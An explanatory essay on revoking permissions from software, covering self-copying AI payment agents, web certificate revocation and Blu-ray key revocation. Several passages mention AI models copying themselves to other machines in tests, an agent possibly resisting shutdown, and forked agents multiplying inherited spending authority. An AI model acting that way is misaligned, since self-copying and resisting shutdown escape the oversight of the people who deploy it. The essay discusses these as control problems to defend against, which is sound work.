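# Can a License Be Revoked from Software That Can Copy Itself?

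## What it means to revoke permission from software

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission before it expires. It has long been routine in computing. Certificate authorities revoke the certificates that identify websites, software companies terminate licenses, and employers cancel the logins of people who leave. A license is permission to run, copy or use software, given by someone entitled to refuse it. Licenses have always been easier to give than to take back, because anyone who has a program's file and a suitable machine can run it even after the license is revoked. AI models make revocation harder still, because many now act for people, spending money and changing records, and some have copied themselves to other machines in tests.

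A trained model consists of its weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools, act on its surroundings and delegate tasks in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model connected to tools so it can act over many steps. An instance is one running copy of a model or agent, and a single set of weights can supply as many instances as there are machines to run them.

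For example, a firm that pays several hundred invoices a month might license an agent from an AI developer to handle them. The developer gives the firm the weights so that it can run the agent on machines it chooses. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank. It accesses the bank's system with a credential, a secret or signed token that a program uses to gain access to a service. One instance runs in the firm's office, another on a server the firm rents from a cloud company, and a third on an outside bookkeeper's server, which the firm does not control. An employee set up the third instance to clear a backlog. The developer then withdraws the license while all three instances are running.

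Payments of this kind are already close to ordinary commerce. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes agents that pay under "mandates", signed records of what a user has authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, has a mode called Human Not Present, in which the user approves constraints beforehand and the agent then completes the purchase alone. Any withdrawal of permission therefore has to take effect when no one is watching the payment.

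### Five acts under one name

"Revoking" the payments agent could mean any of five acts, and different people have the power to carry them out.

| Act | Who can do it | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the legal right to run the software | The developer, by notice to the firm | The firm's permission to run the agent | All three instances, paying as before |
| Cancelling credentials | The bank, often at the firm's request | New payments under the cancelled token | The three processes, their other logins, payments the bank has already accepted |
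| Stopping a running instance | Whoever controls the machine | One process | The other two instances, and a fresh start from the same weights |
| Deleting or locking the weights | Whoever holds the file | New starts from that file | Instances with the weights already in memory, and copies elsewhere |
| Denying hardware | The cloud company or the machine's owner | Every instance on that machine | Instances on other machines; the license, token and weights |

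The developer's notice immediately changes the firm's legal position but doesn't affect the software on any machine. If the cloud company closes the firm's account over an unpaid bill, one instance stops running even though the license and token are still valid and the weights are still usable. Locking the weights means encrypting the file so that it opens only with a key someone else holds. This works well in the office but doesn't affect an unlocked copy at the bookkeeper's.

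Cancelling the bank token achieves most of the practical effect of revocation, because all three instances must use the same bank to pay anyone, wherever they run. But Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the familiar signs of shutdown don't prove that everything has stopped. A service may acknowledge a cancellation that it has only attempted. A process may exit but leave tasks, timers or other credentials on other companies' systems. The bank may also complete a payment that the token authorized before it was revoked, without checking the token again.

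The same paper includes a small test of this. In two runs the controller only cancelled the task, and in another it only retired the authority at its source. An action already scheduled went through each time. When the receiving system also blocked the retired authority, it refused the action, and it refused again after a restart and when a stale process tried. The runs used the authors' own prototype with no outside provider, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often real payment systems fail this way.

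Cancelling a credential can be more or less thorough. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. According to the paper, an agent that has lost only its session may keep its registration and trust relationships. If the bank cancels the token but leaves the agent on its list of approved payers, the agent may be able to obtain another token. Full deletion also has a drawback, because the firm's auditors will want to know which instance paid whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an agent can lose its power to act without the records of its actions being lost.

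Some lawyers want to tie legal revocation to technical revocation. In agency law, the rules on people who act for others, a principal can end an agent's authority by revoking it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts and credentials under which revoking an AI agent's authority also voids every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents it has given part of the job. The proposal responds to a concern the paper takes from the writer Kolt, that an agent might resist shutdown and someone might have to stop each sub-agent separately. Voiding the credentials requires cooperation from the bank and every other service that accepts a derived credential, but not from the agent. The scheme doesn't cover a password that the bookkeeper gave to the instance on his own server.

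### Who checks, and what happens when no news arrives

*Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026), a guide to web standards for digital credentials, describes three roles. An issuer creates a credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. Revocation also needs a way to communicate that a credential has been revoked, such as a published list of each credential's status, and a default for when that information does not arrive.

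The bank issues the token, the agent holds it, and the bank's payment system verifies it with each instruction, so the bank can revoke it without having to tell anyone outside the bank. The developer issues the license and the firm holds it, but there is no verifier, because nothing on the three machines checks whether the license is still valid. The developer could have built in such a check, but it would run on machines that other people control, and they could try to remove it.

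The default matters if the bank relies on a status list kept by another company and cannot reach it. A soft-fail system accepts the token anyway, while a hard-fail system refuses it. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post about web certificates, gives the case against each. Hard-fail turns every network fault into a refusal, so an attacker who disables the status service can stop everyone who depends on it. Soft-fail is useless against an attacker who can block the check, since a blocked check counts as a pass. For the firm, hard-fail could mean that suppliers go unpaid because of another company's outage. Under soft-fail, the revoked agent could go on making payments for as long as someone blocked access to the list.

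Rivest argued in 1998, in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, that the party accepting a credential should decide how recent the proof of its validity must be, because that party runs the risk if the credential is out of date. His example is an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room, which may require proof of employment no more than a day old. A list that the issuer publishes weekly cannot meet that requirement. By the same reasoning, if the bank must make good a wrong payment, the bank should decide how recent the agent's proof has to be, rather than be bound by the issuer's publishing schedule.

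### Revocation and expiry

Expiry is the end of a permission at a date fixed in advance. The permission lapses without anyone having to find the holder or reach the verifier. If permissions have short enough lifetimes, an issuer can withdraw one by declining to renew it.

Relying on expiry means either slow revocation or frequent renewals. If a token lasts for a time *L* and the firm decides at a random moment not to renew it, the agent keeps its access for *L*/2 on average and *L* at most. With one-day tokens, the three instances could keep making payments for up to 24 hours. Five-minute tokens cut this to five minutes, but each instance then needs 288 renewals a day, 864 for all three, and an outage of a few minutes at the renewal service stops legitimate payments too. *SoK: Trusting Self-Sovereign Identity* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, describes the same trade-off, in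 which short lifetimes reduce the work of checking but cannot deliver immediate revocation, and overburden the issuer if they are too short. According to a guide by the company Eco, the AP2 specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

Rivest suggested a middle course, a certificate with two end dates. The issuer guarantees it until the earlier date. Between the two dates it is probably still good, but a careful verifier may ask for a newer one. Nobody should accept it after the later date. A bank could accept a certificate that is between its two dates for a $40 invoice but require a newer one for a $40,000 invoice.

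Expiry still depends on a verifier. The bank's system compares the date on a token with its own clock and rejects the token if it has expired. If the developer had written an end date into the license for the weights, no machine would have checked it, and the bookkeeper's server would have started the model as usual the morning after that date.

### What copying changes

A license binds a person or a firm, but a copy of the software can run on any suitable machine. The developer has a contract with the firm and can demand that it stop using the agent. The bookkeeper has no contract with the developer, but an employee of the firm put the agent on his server and can be asked about it. If the agent had instead copied itself there after being told to clear the backlog, nobody would have requested that copy, and it might have no licensee to whom the developer could send a notice. The law article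 *How to Count AIs* argues that liability depends on tying every action of an AI to some human principal, and that this is unusually hard with entities that can copy, split and merge.

Copying can also multiply a permission. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a payments agent with authority to spend 100 units. The agent produces two successors that pass every check it passed. If each successor inherits the parent's grant, the pair can spend 200 units. An instance that is offline when the firm revokes the original can return later and present a stored grant. Restoring an exact copy of an old version of the software can also restore that version's authority, unless the verifier treats software and authority separately.

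Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger outside the agent's control. A fork divides the parent's 100 units among the successors, and every payment must pass a check against the ledger when it takes effect. They prove that revocation then reaches all dependent descendants, including those that were offline, provided that no payment can bypass the check. The method controls only payments, so a copy on the bookkeeper's server would lose the power to pay but could keep running.

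How much a developer can do about the copy itself depends mainly on where the weights are. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. If the payments agent had used a hosted model, the three instances would have been small programs sending requests to the developer. The developer could have cut off all three, including the bookkeeper's, by closing one account, though payments in the bank's queue would still have gone out. A government has already ordered hosted models switched off.

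An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. After release, the developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll the model back, and a corrected version helps only where users choose to install it. This admission carries some weight because one of the two organizations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can also change the weights and pass them on, so the copies in circulation may differ from the developer's original. The payments license falls between these cases. Only one customer received the weights, under a contract, but within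 months they were on a server that neither party controlled.

### Questions for every case

Three questions apply to revoking any permission, whether it belongs to a website, a disc player or an AI agent: who had to cooperate, how long it took, and what kept running. The bank could cancel its token alone, but only the bookkeeper, or someone with power over him, could clear his server. The time should be counted from the decision to the last action that the old permission allowed, which may come well after the announcement. What kept running is often the hardest to establish, because a copy can run without its existence being reported. Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol has a separate result, "indeterminate", for cases where evidence is missing, and never treats a timeout as success. Past revocations should be judged with the same caution wherever nobody counted the copies.

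## Web certificates: why browsers accepted revoked ones

When a browser connects to an https address, the server has to present a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name to a public key. Certificates are part of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web connections. The site's operator keeps the matching private key secret. Any server that presents the certificate and proves it has the private key can act as that site, reading what visitors type and answering them. Revocation has to withdraw this permission. A private key is only a large number, so a thief who copies it can act as the site too, while the owner still has the original and may notice nothing.

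Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities, or issuers, sign the certificates. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) describes the chain of trust behind them. An issuer first checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by having the applicant post a value the issuer chose. Browsers and operating systems come with a set of root certificates. The holders of the roots sign intermediate certificates, and the holders of the intermediates sign the certificates of ordinary websites. The browser follows the chain back to a root, verifying each signature and date, and should also check whether an issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain.

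Almost any issuer can sign certificates for any domain, so a thief who steals an issuer's signing key, the secret used to make valid certificates, can impersonate any site on the web. Stealing a single site's key only lets the thief impersonate that site.

The issuer can revoke a certificate, but the browser that verifies it was written by another company and runs on the visitor's machine. A revocation protects visitors only if the site's owner reports the problem, the issuer publishes the revocation, and the browser looks it up and refuses the connection.

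### Lists, queries and staples

Suppose a thief copies an online shop's private key and the shop finds out. The shop asks its certificate issuer to revoke the certificate. The issuer adds the certificate's serial number to its certificate revocation list, or CRL, with the time and sometimes a reason. It then signs the list and publishes it at a web address written into the certificate. A visitor's browser should download the list, verify the signature and look for the serial number. The browser may keep its copy until the list expires, so it can miss certificates revoked after the download.

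Revocation lists can be large. Liu and colleagues found that the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and that one of Apple's lists had grown to 76 megabytes, with over 2.6 million entries. To check one entry, a browser must download the whole list before it can finish connecting, which is slow on a phone.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP, replaces the download with a query. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the issuer's server and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually less than a kilobyte long. The visitor still has to wait for the answer, and the query shows the issuer which internet address is visiting which site.

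With stapling, the shop's server periodically fetches the signed answer from the issuer and attaches it to the certificate when a visitor connects. The browser can verify the issuer's signature on the answer without contacting the issuer, which removes the privacy problem and most of the delay. But each site has to turn stapling on, and few did. In March 2015, only about 3% of the certificates in Liu's data were served exclusively by servers that supported stapling. The original version of stapling also covered only the site's own certificate, not the intermediates above it.

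### How soft-fail defeats the check

When a browser gets no answer about whether a certificate has been revoked, the technical standard for certificates gives the status as "undetermined" but does not specify what the browser should do. Most browser makers chose to accept the certificate anyway, which is called soft-fail, so that users would not blame the browser for an issuer's outage.

The thief who copied the shop's key cannot do much with it from a distance, because visitors' traffic still goes to the real shop. To use the key, the thief has to get between a visitor and the shop, for example by controlling the wireless network in a café. When the visitor types the shop's address, the thief's laptop answers with the shop's genuine certificate and proves that it has the key. The browser sends a status query to the issuer, but that query also passes through the thief's laptop, which drops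 it. The browser waits, gives up and accepts the certificate.

Anyone positioned to use the stolen key can therefore usually block the check as well. Under soft-fail, the check mostly catches revoked certificates when nobody is attacking, such as when a shop has forgotten to install its replacement certificate. Ordinary stapling has the same weakness, since the thief can leave out the staple.

Issuers offered a partial remedy called Must-Staple, a mark in the certificate that requires the browser to refuse any connection without a fresh staple. This let a site choose hard-fail for itself. According to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, a notice from the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt, Must-Staple failed because few browsers ever supported it and popular web servers handled stapling so poorly that a site using it risked going offline.

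Liu and colleagues thought that browser makers had given up on hard-fail too easily. They argued that refusing connections would put pressure on issuers with unreliable servers, and that ordinary caching could protect the status servers from overload. This is reasonable as engineering, but browser makers would have had to accept complaints about other companies' outages. The first to adopt hard-fail would have had a browser that failed on sites its competitors could open.

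### Heartbleed and the browser tests

Two studies from the mid-2010s measured how revocation worked in practice. The first used Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public on April 7, 2014. OpenSSL was a free encryption library that many web servers used. It let a client send a short test message and state its length, but the faulty versions didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was about 64,000 bytes long, and get back that much of the server's memory, which might include the private key. OpenSSL kept no log of these messages, so owners of affected servers had to assume their keys had been stolen. Each owner needed to patch the software, get a certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

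*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) found 107,712 unexpired certificates exposed by Heartbleed among the million most popular domains. By the end of April, about three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced 28,652 of them, or 26.7%. More than 87% were still unrevoked.

The team identified 36,781 certificates that owners had replaced because of Heartbleed, but in 60% of these cases nobody had revoked the old certificate. Replacement alone gives the shop a new key, but the thief can keep using the old one until its certificate expires. Some of the unrevoked certificates were not due to expire until 2020. At least 912 replacements used the same key as before, so they gave no protection against a thief who had copied it.

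Most owners of exposed certificates had not asked for them to be revoked, although the technology allowed quick revocation. When the researchers downloaded the revocation lists, issuers had signed 95% of them within the previous 24 hours, so a new entry could have gone out within a day. But somebody had to decide to revoke each certificate and then request it, and revocations fell every weekend, even in the first weeks after the announcement. The study could not show how many keys attackers had stolen, because the attack left no trace.

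Liu's team followed the same process through to the browser. They used 74 scans of the internet from between October 2013 and March 2015 and checked the certificates against the issuers' revocation lists. Issuers had revoked over 8% of the unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the share had been just over 1%. Among certificates that servers were still presenting, the revoked share was under 1%, so an ordinary visitor would rarely have met one. The other revoked certificates were the danger, because a thief could still present them after their owners had retired them.

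The researchers then built a test site with 244 certificate configurations and visited it with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser in its default settings checked every certificate in the chain and refused when it could not get an answer. Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox used only OCSP and ignored revocation lists. Chrome on a Mac checked only "extended validation" certificates, which cost more and require issuers to verify the owner's identity more thoroughly.

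None of the mobile browsers tested checked whether certificates had been revoked. The Android browsers requested a staple but ignored it, completing the connection even when the staple listed the certificate as revoked. Soft-fail does not explain those connections, because the browser had received the revoked status.

Chrome also had a separate list of revoked certificates, called the CRLSet, which Google compiled and sent to every copy of the browser. Because the list was already on the visitor's machine, an attacker in a café could not block Chrome from checking it. But Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes, and only 41,105 of the 11,461,935 revoked certificates in the study, or 0.35%, ever appeared in it. Coverage was better for the thousand most popular domains, at 41 of 392 revocations, or about 10%.

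Liu and colleagues saw a deadlock in these results. Site owners argued that they did not need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers argued that they did not need to check because owners rarely revoked certificates.

### DigiCert's five days

An issuer can also fail to revoke on time. In July 2024 the American company DigiCert found a mistake in one of its methods for checking that customers controlled their domains. A customer could prove control by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's address records. The value should have begun with an underscore, which DigiCert's system had sometimes left out since about 2019. The mistake did not involve a stolen key, but the Baseline Requirements, written by a body of issuers and browser makers called the CA/Browser Forum, gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke every affected certificate.

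Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, a report for the issuer on Mozilla's public bug tracker, gives the sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 02:17 | DigiCert files a first public report of the mistake |
| July 29, 22:36 | DigiCert has its list of certificates and warns customers that it will revoke them within 24 hours |
| July 30, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a court to stop it |
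| July 30, about 19:00 | The court grants a temporary restraining order |
| July 30, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to give all customers up to 120 hours |
| August 3, 19:30 | DigiCert completes the revocation of 83,267 web certificates |

DigiCert started its 24-hour count when it had the serial numbers, more than 20 hours after its first public report. Revoking the certificates took about 117 hours from the customer warnings, or 137 hours from the first report.

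A temporary restraining order is a short-term court order that forbids an action until a judge can consider the matter properly, and a court can hear the request with only one side present. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from a later meeting, summarizes Alegeus's case. Alegeus argued that it could not replace all its certificates in the time it had, and that losing them would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits. It also argued that DigiCert had promised valid certificates, had caused the problem through its own error and would suffer no harm from waiting.

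A judge stopped the revocation within a day, although DigiCert had the legal right and the technical means to revoke. A clause in DigiCert's standard subscriber agreement, which a critic quoted in the bug tracker, allowed the company to revoke without notice where industry standards required it. DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus had accepted an agreement with a right to revoke but, on its lawyers' advice, would not confirm the exact wording. According to the Forum's slides, the court did not receive all the contract documents.

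The order protected only one customer. DigiCert itself chose to extend the delay to everyone else, after talking to browser makers and to customers who ran critical infrastructure. It had planned to refuse all requests for more time, so it had no procedure for judging them. Once it made one exception, many customers began claiming exceptional circumstances. Separating the real emergencies from the other requests overwhelmed the staff. On August 1 they gave up sorting and let every certificate that had not been replaced run until the final deadline.

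DigiCert said 24 hours was too short to replace so many certificates because most customers still replaced theirs by hand. Many did not see the warning in time. Some took the email for a phishing attempt, and others never logged in to the account page where DigiCert had posted a notice. Even some customers with automated systems could not replace their certificates in time, because their software had no way to receive a signal to renew early. DigiCert committed to only one remedy, which was to support ARI, an extension that lets an issuer send that signal.

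Critics in the thread that Rowley opened found this inadequate. One asked how ARI could help customers who had no automation. Another argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. That would have followed the rule, but it would have cut off services that people depended on over a missing underscore. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant exceptions, but accepted that customers faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure. DigiCert said it did not know how to deal with future restraining orders.

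The same problem occurred on a larger scale in October 2026. The issuer GoDaddy discovered that its certificates did not match its own published policy, and the rules gave it five days to revoke 404,607 of them. It had revoked 170,566, or 42%, by the deadline on October 18, according to its incident report on Bugzilla, *GoDaddy* (2026). Less than six hours later it had revoked 227,422 and was still contacting the remaining customers by email, text message and telephone.

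### Lists that arrive in advance

By 2026 browser makers had largely settled on sending revocations to browsers in advance. Mozilla's system for Firefox, CRLite, compresses the revocations of all known web certificates into a file small enough for every user to download. The original design uses a series of filters. The first flags every revoked certificate but also, by chance, some good ones. Public logs record the web's certificates, so Mozilla can work out beforehand which good ones the first filter will flag and put them in a second filter. The second filter's mistakes go into a third, and so on until none remain.

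A lookup in a local file takes almost no time, reveals nothing to the issuer and gives an attacker no query to block. Local lookups also made OCSP unnecessary for many issuers. The Forum had made OCSP optional for them in August 2023, as Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service* recounts. Let's Encrypt shut its service down on August 6, 2025. Aas's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since a government could compel an issuer to record who visits which site. Another reason was the cost of running the service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Google Trust Services, Google's certificate business, postponed its OCSP removal to May 1, 2026 because some users needed more time, according to its *October 2025* (2025).

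An incident in October 2026 tested the new arrangement. On October 17 a researcher reported that eight intermediate certificates belonging to the Indian issuer eMudhra had private keys that anyone could guess. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains the fault. In this type of key pair, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve and multiplication means adding together *d* copies of *G*. Working back from the public key to *d* is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number. For eMudhra's certificates *d* was a single byte, and in one case it was 4. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in under a second, and anyone could have done the same since April 2025.

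Six of the eight keys could sign a certificate for any website. Chrome blocked them that evening through its CRLSet, and Firefox followed a few hours later with a similar list for intermediates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, dates Apple's block to October 19 and Microsoft's to October 20. The browser makers could act without a request from any owner and without waiting for the issuer to publish the revocations. For the main browsers, the time from report to protection had fallen to hours. Chrome also protects users by rejecting certificates that do not appear in the public logs, and no website certificates from these intermediates had appeared there.

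Other software was much slower. Helme lists curl (a common download tool), Python, Java and git among the many programs that by default rely on a file of trusted roots on the machine and never check for revocation. eMudhra and Sectigo, another issuer that had also signed the certificates, had both revoked them, but this had no effect on such programs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which Apple warned that several command-line tools on the Mac ignored both its block and the revocation. An AI agent that fetches files with curl or Python depends on the same tools.

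Ubuntu 26.10, a version of the Linux operating system released in autumn 2026, includes a copy of curl that checks certificates against CRLite data and refreshes that data every six hours. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next*, reports that the previous version connected to a test site with a revoked certificate and the new one refused. On a new machine, curl doesn't have this protection until the first download of the data finishes. Ubuntu's developers plan to add the check to OpenSSL in Ubuntu 27.04, which would extend it to most of the more than 1,000 packages that use that library directly.

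### Letting certificates run out

Browser makers and issuers have also made certificates expire sooner so that they rely less on revocation. A browser checks the end date against its own clock, as the bank does with its tokens, so the thief in the café has no message to block. Every copy the thief makes expires at the same moment as the original.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps. Twenty-five issuers and all four voting browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favor, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation works only if several parties act, and that they often do not, even when the rules set a clear deadline, but that the enforcement of end dates is "incredibly reliable". It adds that short lifetimes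 also help when nobody thinks to revoke a certificate, such as when a domain changes hands and its former owner still has a valid one.

If a thief copies a key at a random moment and no browser checks for revocation, the thief can use it for half the certificate's lifetime on average, as with the payments agent's tokens. The table gives this average for each step of the schedule, which Helme also sets out, and for the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt now offers.

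| Maximum lifetime | Certificates issued | Mean exposure | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Before March 15, 2026 | 199 days | 0.9 |
| 200 days | From March 15, 2026 | 100 days | 1.8 |
| 100 days | From March 15, 2027 | 50 days | 3.7 |
| 47 days | From March 15, 2029 | 23.5 days | 7.8 |
| 6 days | At the site's choice | 3 days | 61 |

In practice the exposure can be longer, because careful operators replace certificates before they expire, which leaves a stolen key more time. If a site replaces its 47-day certificates after 30 days, a theft falls on average on day 15, and the thief has 32 days instead of 23.5. The calculation also holds only if each replacement uses a new key, and Zhang and colleagues found that up to 53% of replacement certificates in their data used the old one. A thief who has that key can keep using it with the new certificate, which the site sends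 to every visitor. Shorter lifetimes would not have solved the eMudhra problem either, because someone with an issuer's signing key can make a new certificate whenever the last one expires.

If a 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes had applied during Heartbleed in 2014, and every site had patched its server and changed its key on April 7, the last exposed certificate would have expired on May 24 without anyone revoking it. Under the rules of the time, some exposed certificates remained valid for up to six years.

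In late 2026 the 200-day limit is in force, though the last 398-day certificates can run until April 2027. DigiCert limits its certificates to 199 days and will reduce that to 99 on March 1, 2027. Let's Encrypt will shorten its standard certificates from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and plans to reach 45 in 2028. Sites have been able to choose the 45-day version since May 2026. Any site can also request a six-day certificate (160 hours, to be exact), but Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* quotes the issuer as having no plan to make these the default. The Baseline Requirements do not require issuers to revoke such short-lived certificates, since they would expire at about the time the issuer would have to revoke them.

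Short-lived certificates have to be renewed automatically. A person can replace one certificate a year by hand, but can't realistically replace one every six days on each of several hundred servers. DigiCert's experience in 2024 suggests that many organizations were unprepared, and DigiCert favored shorter lifetimes because they would force customers to automate. But the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained in the vote, warned that sites that fail to automate might abandon encryption and go back to plain HTTP, according to *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, an article by AppViewX, which sells certificate management. Those sites would be less protected than they are with a long-lived certificate.

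Short lifetimes also make every site depend on its issuer being available. A site that renews its 160-hour certificate at the halfway point has 80 hours to spare. If the issuer failed on a Friday evening, just as the renewal was due, the certificate would expire early on Tuesday and browsers would start blocking visitors. With a one-year certificate and a month's margin, the same failure would go unnoticed. GoDaddy suspended issuance for a time in October 2026 while it corrected its policy documents. Operators can reduce the risk by arranging for a second issuer, but that gives them one more system to maintain.

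Expiry also strengthens the issuer's legal position. Alegeus needed a court to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates. A customer whose certificate is about to expire would need a court to make the issuer sign a new one, and to do so again a few weeks or days later. An issuer, or a government with power over it, could therefore take a site offline by declining to renew its certificate. Expiring tokens for AI agents and expiring licenses for chips would give their issuers the same power.

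## Copy protection on discs and streams: replacing leaked keys

A disc player may never connect to the internet, so a film studio can't rely on it to download a revocation list or renew a certificate. The companies behind HD DVD and Blu-ray, two high-definition disc formats of the 2000s, put the revocations on the discs instead. Their system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), is a form of digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits what buyers can do with films, music and software. Eight companies back AACS, including Sony, Toshiba, Disney and Warner Bros., and their licensing body, AACS LA, supplies the keys to player makers.

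### Revocation by disc

Disc makers encrypt each film with a title key. A second key, the Media Key, unlocks the title key. A player has to calculate the Media Key by combining the secret device keys its manufacturer installed with a table on the disc called the Media Key Block. AACS LA's technical specification, *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (2012), explains how AACS LA prepares this block so that every player except the revoked ones calculates the right key.

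The method uses a tree of keys. In a system with eight players, each player is at the end of a branch and can work out every key in the tree except those on the path from its own position to the root. To revoke player 3, AACS LA encrypts the Media Key with the key at player 3's position, which only the other seven players can work out. To revoke players 3 and 4, which are neighbors, AACS LA uses the key at the point where their branches meet, which neither of them can work out. If the revoked players are further apart, such as 3 and 6, AACS LA treats each half of the tree as a smaller tree with its own keys and encrypts the Media Key once for each half.

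The real tree has room for about 2.1 billion players. Each revocation adds an average of 1.28 encrypted entries of 21 bytes, so revoking a thousand players takes about 27 kilobytes. Manufacturers may give every player its own device keys or share one set among many players. If all copies of a program share one set, revoking it stops them all.

A disc player can't soft-fail as browsers do, because a revoked player can't decrypt the film without the Media Key, even if its owner modifies the player. Nobody can intercept the revocation, since it arrives on the same disc as the film. But factory-pressed discs can't be changed, so those sold before the revocation keep their old Media Key Block, and the revoked player can still read them.

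PCs are a partial exception. In a PC the disc drive and the player program are separate, and each checks the other before they exchange data. New discs carry a list of revoked player programs, and the drive stores the newest list it has read. Inserting one new disc can therefore stop a revoked program from playing old discs in that drive too.

### The leaked keys of 2007

In late February 2007 a player's key appeared on the internet for the first time. People had been publishing cracks for individual discs for more than two months, but a player key opened every disc that the player could read.

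AACS LA announced that it had worked with manufacturers to "expire" the keys of certain PC programs, which meant revoking them. Owners could get new keys through an online update, which AACS LA wanted them to install before discs carrying the revocation went on sale.

The first of those discs were due in shops on Tuesday, May 22. *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, a May 18 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains why they took three months. The contract with player makers required AACS LA to give them 90 days' notice before revoking their keys, so that they could update their products. Ninety days before May 22 was February 21, so the notice period accounts for nearly all of the delay.

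Some customers got the new discs early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. Then on May 17, five days before the release date, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its disc-copying program AnyDVD to copy the new discs. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others.

AACS LA could revoke this key too, once it knew which player the key came from. A reader of the post suggested a way to find out without reverse-engineering AnyDVD. AACS LA could make a test disc that only half of all players can read, see whether AnyDVD copies it, and keep halving the remaining group. Even with 2.1 billion possible players, this would take at most 31 test discs. But the 90 days would then start again, leaving discs in the shops copyable until at least the middle of August. Princeton CITP thought that new contracts could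 shorten the cycle somewhat, though making and shipping discs would still take several weeks. Attackers with several keys in reserve can release them one at a time, without a notice period.

Honest customers also had to keep their players updated. One reader bought the BBC series *Planet Earth* on Blu-ray and found a slip in the box from Warner, which advised that the player might need an update "to ensure the best possible viewing experience" but did not mention revoked keys.

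### How much a studio can keep

Princeton CITP's *AACS*, another post in the same series, models this contest mathematically. It starts with the extra revenue a studio gets from protection, which is what the studio would earn if nobody could break AACS minus what it would earn if AACS had no effect. This protected value is highest when a disc comes out and then decays exponentially with a time constant of *L* days, so about 63% of it comes in the first *L* days.

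Attackers break a new player every *C* days on average, at random moments. They can then destroy the remaining protected value of every disc already on sale, by distributing the films or the keys that decrypt them. Once they have used a broken player in this way, AACS LA can revoke it for future discs, and the attackers need another. If both sides play as well as they can, the studio keeps approximately

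*C* / (*C* + *L*)

of the protected value. A simpler case shows where this comes from. Suppose attackers use every broken player immediately. A disc then earns its protected revenue until the next break, after a random wait *T* that averages *C*. By that time it has earned 1 − e^(−*T*/*L*) of its protected value, and the average of this over all possible waits is exactly *C*/(*C* + *L*). In the full model attackers do better by holding a new break back for a while after each revocation, so that more discs are on sale when they use it.

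If a break takes three weeks (*C*) and a disc's value decays over 26 weeks (*L*), the studio keeps 3/29 of the protected value, or about 10%. If the break takes five years (260 weeks) instead, the studio keeps 260/286, or 91%. Princeton CITP had no good data for either number but guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* months, which would be "bad news for AACS".

The formula leaves out the 90 days' notice. In the simpler case, new discs remain open to an exposed key for *D* weeks, and attackers don't look for another key in the meantime. The studio's share is then multiplied by *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* is 13 weeks, the 10% in the first example falls to about 2%. The share is even smaller if an attacker already has the next key, as SlySoft did.

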